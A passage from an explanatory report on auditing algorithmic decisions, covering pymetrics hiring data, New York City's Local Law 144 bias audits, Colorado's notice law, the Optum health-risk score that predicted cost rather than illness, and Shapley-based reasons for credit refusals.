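It is less clear that the shared vendor caused the overlap in rejections. Independent employers would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which about 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large US companies, and rejections there did match the independent baseline. But the resumes in that experiment were made about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that real applicants have. The comparison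 therefore can't separate the effect of a common algorithm from the effect of employers agreeing about who is qualified. They acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

The 4% also amounts to only about 20 people, since just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions. About 84% applied to only one. Pymetrics does share models and reuse scores, though, and this would matter more if a single vendor screened most of the jobs in a field.

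### The company's response

Harver, a hiring technology company, acquired Pymetrics in August 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the findings, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The data agreement required the researchers to show pymetrics any publication 30 days in advance. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the paper, but the published version describes no such efforts. The company could not veto the study, and its staff helped the researchers understand the data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

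The most recent public figures come from an audit for New York City that predates the study's publication. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* contains the July 2025 report, for which the auditing firm BABL AI checked Harver's testing of applications from 2024. Among the groups large enough to count, Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, and Asian applicants had the lowest impact ratio, at 0.914. In the earlier pooled data, Black applicants had the lowest selection rate of the four main groups.

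Harver may have improved its models, or the mix of jobs and applicants may have changed. The report doesn't show which explanation is right, because it pools results across all models and leaves out 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two thirds of the total. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was already 0.90 in the years when 82 positions failed.

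## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Pymetrics chose to let researchers audit its software, but New York City has made some audits compulsory under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The audits compare selection rates by race and sex. Employers can keep using a tool whatever the comparison shows, and the law doesn't require anyone to explain the result.

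### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer does any one of the following:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds

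The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers screening at any stage, for jobs based at a New York City office and for remote jobs attached to one. It protects only people who have applied, so a tool that searches a resume bank for people to invite to apply needs no audit.

The city does not approve or license auditors. An auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a material financial interest in either company, or have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. The vendor can arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible if no audit is done.

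For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. A complete audit covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of sex and racial or ethnic category, which makes 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must include the ratios, the selection rates and numbers of applicants used to calculate them, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

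For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The published impact ratio is $0.48/0.52 = 0.92$. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 14 are from A and 6 from B, the impact ratio for interviews is $0.06/0.14 = 0.43$.

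Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, although a general statement on the careers page is enough for job applicants. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. An employer need not offer another way of applying unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates candidates' rights when it describes this as a right to "opt out".

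### No pass mark and no reasons

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of a bias audit. One news headline wrongly announced, when the law took effect, that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply to the employer, and the published figure might help someone sue.

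The auditor also doesn't have to find out why a ratio is low. The rules don't require the auditor to attribute the disparity to particular inputs, search for proxies or examine the model itself. This is slightly odd, because the city's definition of machine learning refers to techniques that identify a model's inputs and their relative importance, and the use of such techniques is part of what brings a tool under the law.

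Rejected applicants get no reasons either. The closest they get is the notice they received beforehand, which might say that the tool assesses "problem solving" but need not say how the tool measures this or how the applicant did.

The required ratios also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of public comments on the city's rules that found industry lobbying had influenced both this narrow focus and the definition of a covered tool.

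### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and search for the documents the law requires. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures don't show how many employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Suppose two companies use the same scoring tool, and nobody outside the companies can see how much weight they give its score. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, more than the interview (35%) or the resume (25%), so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and resume 35% each, so it doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule the rest.

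Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer was supposed to have one. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and decided not to publish them.

Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with bad figures may prefer risking the fine to publishing them. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Those ratios come from employers that were willing to publish, so they are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

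### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register, and some employers had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

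They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This sounds much worse than the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above that level, but both can be true. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is

$$1 - 0.96^{20} = 0.56$$

None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

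Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. A correct ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the group for comparison. Leaving out a group can make a tool appear to meet the four-fifths rule when it doesn't. For example, if a small group has a selection rate of 70%, the next highest group 60% and Black applicants 50%, the correct ratio for Black applicants is $0.50/0.70 = 0.71$, but without the small group it becomes $0.50/0.60 = 0.83$.

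An audit should use records of real applicants, but the auditor may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. The city has set no requirements for test data and no threshold for significance. Gerchick and colleagues found that about 16% of the reports used test data, and they could not tell whether another 9% did. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same pass rate, so the ratios between those rates are close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another report, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

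Three quarters of the reports used real records, but an auditor may combine records from several employers and different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's screening tools that seemed to repeat results from the same underlying analyses. A JetBlue applicant can't tell from such a report how much of it is about JetBlue. Pooling can also hide a disparity in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

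**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. The city does not let auditors fill the gap by inferring race from, for example, a name. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest rates that were possible for each group. If $x$ people are of unknown race, and group $a$ has $a_{\text{app}}$ known applicants of whom $a_{\text{sel}}$ were selected, the group's true selection rate $SR_a$ satisfies

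$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}} + x} \;\le\; SR_a \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{sel}} + x}{a_{\text{app}} + x}$$

Both limits are calculated as if everyone of unknown race belonged to the group, with all of them rejected for the lower limit and all of them selected for the upper limit.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 applicants known to be Black, and the tool selected 450 of them. The most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, so the reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 400 applicants did not state their race. The table shows what the ratio could be if the most selected group's rate stays at 50%.

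| What the audit says about the 400 | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that they exist | 450 / 1,400 = 32% | 850 / 1,400 = 61% | 0.64 to 1.21 |
| The tool selected 180 of them | 450 / 1,220 = 37% | 630 / 1,180 = 53% | 0.74 to 1.07 |

Gerchick and colleagues used the method in the first row and found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. This is a worst case rather than an estimate, because it assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is very unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing people had the same racial mix as everyone else. The second row shows an easy improvement they recommend, which is for the employer to publish how many people of unknown race its tool selected. The employer already knows this number, and publishing it would narrow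 the range, but the law does not require it.

### The Comptroller's audit

The office of the New York State Comptroller examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published its findings in December 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

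According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, which it could have done. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about employers that had posted audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing.

The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations of the audit law, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

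Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller disagreed, saying the department could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller seems to be right, because the department defended its approach by citing a lack of resources. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it's hard to give that much weight when so few complaints could get through.

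The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to research why complaints were so rare, or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

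Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research division for data-heavy investigations. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a speech in which Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI. Prices and subscriptions were also early priorities, so the department will have to divide its attention between them and hiring audits. More investigators could find employers that failed to publish a required audit, but they can't hold employers to a pass mark, because the law doesn't set one.

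### False assurance, or a base for enforcement

Critics worry about "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its product look trustworthy. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

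These companies could have called their tools fair before the law took effect, but now they can attribute that verdict to an independent auditor working under a city law. A job seeker would have to read the report closely to notice that it was about invented applicants.

One argument for publication is that it gives regulators evidence they would otherwise not have. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, usually learns a company's selection rates only after somebody complains. Local Law 144 puts some of those rates online. The city's department refers discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a separate city law, and a low published ratio would give such a claim a starting point. Without the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the random scores, and the Comptroller would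 have had no audits to check.

One weakness of this reply is that an employer with bad figures takes a legal risk by publishing them. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers who disclose under a local law. The more useful published ratios become for enforcement, the stronger an employer's incentive to decide that a tool isn't covered. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, in a standard format that states the tool's version. This would deal with much of the problem if employers also had less freedom to decide which tools are covered.

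Federal enforcement has also become less likely. Since 1991, the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employment practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281), and in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The statute remains in force, so applicants can still sue employers themselves, and states and cities can still enforce their own laws. A private lawyer or the city's human rights commission is therefore more likely than the EEOC to take an interest in a low ratio in a New York audit.

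### Colorado's notices

By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires no bias audit and no published ratios, but gives individuals some information after a decision goes against them. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

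Colorado's law covers employment, credit, housing, insurance and several other fields. A tool is covered if its output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. An employer that gives its tool's score 30% of the weight, and so is not covered by New York's law, would probably have duties under Colorado's.

Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, they must also send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

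New York City's law does not require employers to give applicants reasons for a rejection. An employer could apparently comply by writing that it used a tool to score all applicants and interviewed only the top 20. A rejected applicant might learn that the tool used their employment history, but not that a two-year gap had lowered their score. US lenders, by contrast, must state the principal reasons when they refuse credit.

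Under the statute's provisions on human review, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, and that reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the tool's output. Someone must therefore be able to identify these factors, but the statute doesn't expressly require anyone to tell the applicant what they are. The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may let companies with thousands of applicants avoid it. Applicants can have factual errors in their data corrected, but not a prediction or a score.

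The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, which may set standards for describing a tool's role. The rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on October 26, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final version only shortly before it applied, and asked for a year's delay. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

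New York places all the duties on employers, but Colorado also gives some to developers, who must tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. In Colorado, developers and employers also share liability for discrimination according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own violations to the other.

Enforcement may be as limited as in New York. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

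California's rules come closer to requiring reasons. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states in *A view from DC* (2026), California's rules, which also apply from January 1, 2027, let people ask how a tool processed their information to produce its output. But the rules cover only decisions made without human involvement. An applicant has no right to that explanation if a recruiter understands the tool's score, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

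## A health-risk score whose bias lay in what it predicted

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They traced this disparity to the developer's choice to predict the cost of patients' care, whereas neither study of pymetrics could identify the cause of the disparity in its recommendations.

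Their paper does not name the product. Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, attributes it to Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, and Government Technology identifies it as Impact Pro. The auditors got their data from a large academic hospital that used the score. They signed no confidentiality agreement and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished, so the company had no say over the study.

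### Equal scores, unequal health

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all of them insured, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

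Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with what happened to the patients in the following year. They counted a score $R$ as unbiased with respect to an outcome $Y$ if Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcome on average:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The result depends on the choice of $Y$. The score failed when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

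A comparison of selection rates, as in New York's hiring audits, would have suggested the opposite problem. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The impact ratio for white patients was therefore

$$\frac{0.823/0.881}{0.177/0.119} = 0.63$$

which is below four-fifths. But the Black patients in this sample were sicker to begin with, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and selection rates take no account of who needed the help.

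To estimate how many Black patients the score was leaving out, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) both mistakenly attribute this increase to predicting illness instead of cost. The simulation swapped patients according to their actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the change was smaller.

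### Tracing the gap to the target

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only that would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The gap arises because equally ill patients don't cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Holding the specific conditions constant reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker, on average, to reach the same predicted cost and score. Predicting cost more accurately would not remove the gap.

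The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers trained all three on the same patients with the same inputs, again without race, and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

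| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The model became worse at finding patients with high total costs, but hardly any worse at finding those with high avoidable costs. Care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that wanted to save money had little reason to prefer total cost as the target.

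Doctors did not correct for the choice of target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83 in the study's own test), although Obermeyer and colleagues interpret it as a small correction by doctors. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the group 29.2% Black.

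This is a causal account of the disparity because it identifies something the developer could change and shows what happens after the change. It doesn't fully explain why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes from earlier research, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Researchers can't tell from the hospital's data how much each cause contributes. Kusner and Loftus write in a 2020 commentary, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many different causal models could have led to the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

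### What a faithful attribution would have shown

Feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs, could not have revealed this bias. Suppose a model predicts next year's cost as $1,000, plus $2,000 for each chronic condition, plus half of last year's spending. The average patient has two conditions and spent $6,000, so the average prediction is $8,000. Two patients are equally ill, with the same four conditions, but one has trouble getting appointments and spent much less.

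| | Easy access to care | Poor access to care |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending last year | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Predicted cost | $14,000 | $11,000 |
| Attribution to conditions | +$4,000 | +$4,000 |
| Attribution to past spending | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |

For a weighted sum like this, the attribution to an input is its weight times its distance from the average.

Suppose the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $12,000, and next year the two patients cost exactly what the model predicted. The predictions and attributions are both completely accurate, yet only one of two equally ill patients gets help. If the hospital retrained the model to predict flare-ups, and past spending added no information about flare-ups beyond the other inputs, both patients would get the same score.

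The attributions can't reveal this problem because they divide up a predicted cost, and the patients' later health is not part of that calculation. To find the problem, an auditor has to compare the score with a measure of health.

An attribution might still give an alert auditor a hint. In the example, it shows that low past spending kept the second patient out of a programme for sick people, which looks odd. But low past spending does predict low future cost, so the auditor can object to it only after deciding that the score should measure something other than cost. Deleting the input may not help much, since the number of procedures and prescriptions also reflects access to care. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, advises auditors to concentrate on the target rather than the inputs.

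That advice needs qualifying when a developer has no better target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that adding an input can improve a model's prediction of a proxy while worsening its prediction of what the developer cares about. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future but may be more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood will then predict arrests better and crime worse.

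They proved that, when the prediction is linear in the input, leaving it out helps if

$$\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $Z$ the input in question and $X$ the other inputs. In words, among people who are otherwise alike, the input goes up with the proxy and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. A faithful attribution would show neighbourhood raising the predicted risk of arrest, without any sign that it was moving the estimate of crime in the wrong direction. Unfortunately, developers can rarely check the condition from data, because they seldom observe the true outcome.

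### What the manufacturer did

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed their result. In total, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The improvement is large, but the test may overstate it somewhat, because it counted chronic conditions and the health part of the new target presumably used a similar measure. The published figures don't show whether the gaps in blood pressure or blood sugar shrank as much.

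It is not clear that hospitals ever received the corrected score. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration with "the goal of rolling these improvements out" in a later version. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that there was no problem with the algorithm or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied, in a statement quoted by Government Technology, that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Obermeyer and colleagues had also found that the model predicted cost well, but this didn't address the criticism.

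Obermeyer told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not say whether Optum's was one of them. He said many developers still marketed cost predictions as predictions of "health needs", and proposed that public programmes such as Medicare refuse to pay for products described this way.

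Obermeyer also told the senators that an auditor can test a score for this fault without opening the "black box". His own study supports this, since it did not rely on the model's parameters. But it needed the patients' later medical records and knowledge of the outcome the model was built to predict, and an auditor with only black-box access would have had neither.

### Illness is hard to measure too

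One objection is that any replacement for cost will have its own faults. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so people who can't get to a doctor look healthier than they are. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which deals with biased data under the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias "inevitable" and lists underdiagnosis among its causes.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept this objection in their playbook, but argue that diagnoses and laboratory values are still far less biased than cost. They recommend checking a score against several measures with different weaknesses. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in the 2019 study was probably wider than 4.8 against 3.8. The objection therefore doesn't justify using cost as the target, but a model trained on diagnoses could pass an audit based on diagnoses and still fail to identify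 the people with the worst access to care.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) shows how much the prediction target can matter when models are used to choose which people without a recorded diabetes diagnosis should get a test. A model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, while one trained on measured blood sugar found 89%. The proportion found among white participants was the same for both models.

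However, the second model achieved this mostly by giving non-white participants a much larger share of the tests. Each model selected 10% of all participants, but the second selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis, while the first selected 26%. Under both models, about 3% of those selected had diabetes, compared with 2.6% of the whole group, so neither was much better than chance at picking out individuals within the group. The new target was still useful because it moved tests to a group with more undiagnosed disease.

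Another of the playbook's examples avoids some of this trouble by collecting new data. A health organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. Treating everyone without a blood sugar result as healthy would have excluded people who never saw a doctor. So the organisation trained its model only on people who had taken the test, used the model to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk.

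A deeper problem with using illness as the target is that care management is supposed to go to the patients who will benefit most, who may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two that are getting worse. To predict benefit directly, a developer would need evidence of how similar patients fared with and without the programme.

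Sometimes an organisation needs to predict spending. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays private health plans more for members it expects to cost more. If a group has received too little care in the past, a payment formula fitted to past spending will give plans too little money to treat that group properly. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in 2025, tests formulas that still predict spending but adjust payments for minority groups to match "fair spending targets", which require someone to decide what fair spending would be.

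Some recent proposals would make auditors examine such decisions. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of a consequential system to record who chose its objective, which alternatives they considered and what proxies they used. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, from October 2026, proposes a "proxy audit" before deployment, in which the developer and the health system establish what the target measures and for whom. For the care management score, this audit would have compared predicted costs with clinical records for each group, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did years later. The paper also recommends monitoring who enrols after deployment, because patients with an equal chance of a place may still be unable to take it up if they distrust the health system or don't speak the language.

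## Credit decisions: checking the reasons and the disparities

Unlike employers in New York, US lenders must give reasons to the applicants they reject. An auditor can therefore check whether the stated reasons match what the lending model used, as well as whether the model approves some groups much less often than others. For decades, the standards for both checks came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. In July 2026, the federal regulator dropped the rule on disparities from Regulation B and kept the rule on reasons.

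### What the notice must contain

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either states the principal reasons or tells the applicant they can ask for them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the legal standard for these reasons to the official interpretation of Regulation B. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is enough.

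The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants improve their credit records or correct mistakes in them.

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each item in the record, so the lender can look for the items on which the applicant lost the most points. Most machine learning models have no such points. The official interpretation gives two examples of methods but doesn't prescribe one. The lender can compare the applicant with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or for all applicants, and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

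### From attributions to reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method they developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. They demonstrated it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. A neural network predicted each person's risk of default from ten inputs, and the lender refused anyone with a predicted risk above 25%.

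1. The lender chooses an approved applicant, real or invented, as a reference. Nair and colleagues invented one by taking the 75th percentile of every input. This person's predicted risk was 1.6%.
2. It measures the gap between the two people in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, so the gap was $-0.876 - (-4.117) = 3.241$.
3. It divides the gap among the inputs. It switches them from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.
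4. It adds up the contributions by topic, because several inputs may measure nearly the same thing.
5. It names the topics with the largest contributions in the notice.

The third step is the Shapley calculation with one change: the reference applicant's values stand in for the missing inputs, where SHAP would average over a population. With only two inputs, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\bigr]$$

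where $f$ is the model's log-odds of default, $D$ marks the declined applicant's values and $A$ the approved reference's. Ten inputs require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ evaluations of the model, which a computer can do quickly.

The table shows the result for two refused applicants.

| Topic | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
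| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

A notice to the lower-risk applicant would name a short credit history and too many inquiries.

Grouping related inputs can change the reasons an applicant receives. For the higher-risk applicant, three inputs measured past-due debt. Without grouping, the two largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.850) and the amount past due (1.712), so an applicant given two reasons would have received nearly the same one twice. After grouping, credit history comes second. Nair and colleagues also group related inputs because switching them separately can create combinations that rarely occur in the data, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

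### How the reference applicant changes the reason

Suppose a lender's risk score is the number of late payments plus 0.04 times the percentage of available credit in use, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. An applicant who has two late payments and uses 60% of their available credit has a score of $2 + 2.4 = 4.4$. The lender could compare this applicant with either of two people who just passed.

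| | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 1 |
| Credit in use | 50% | 25% |
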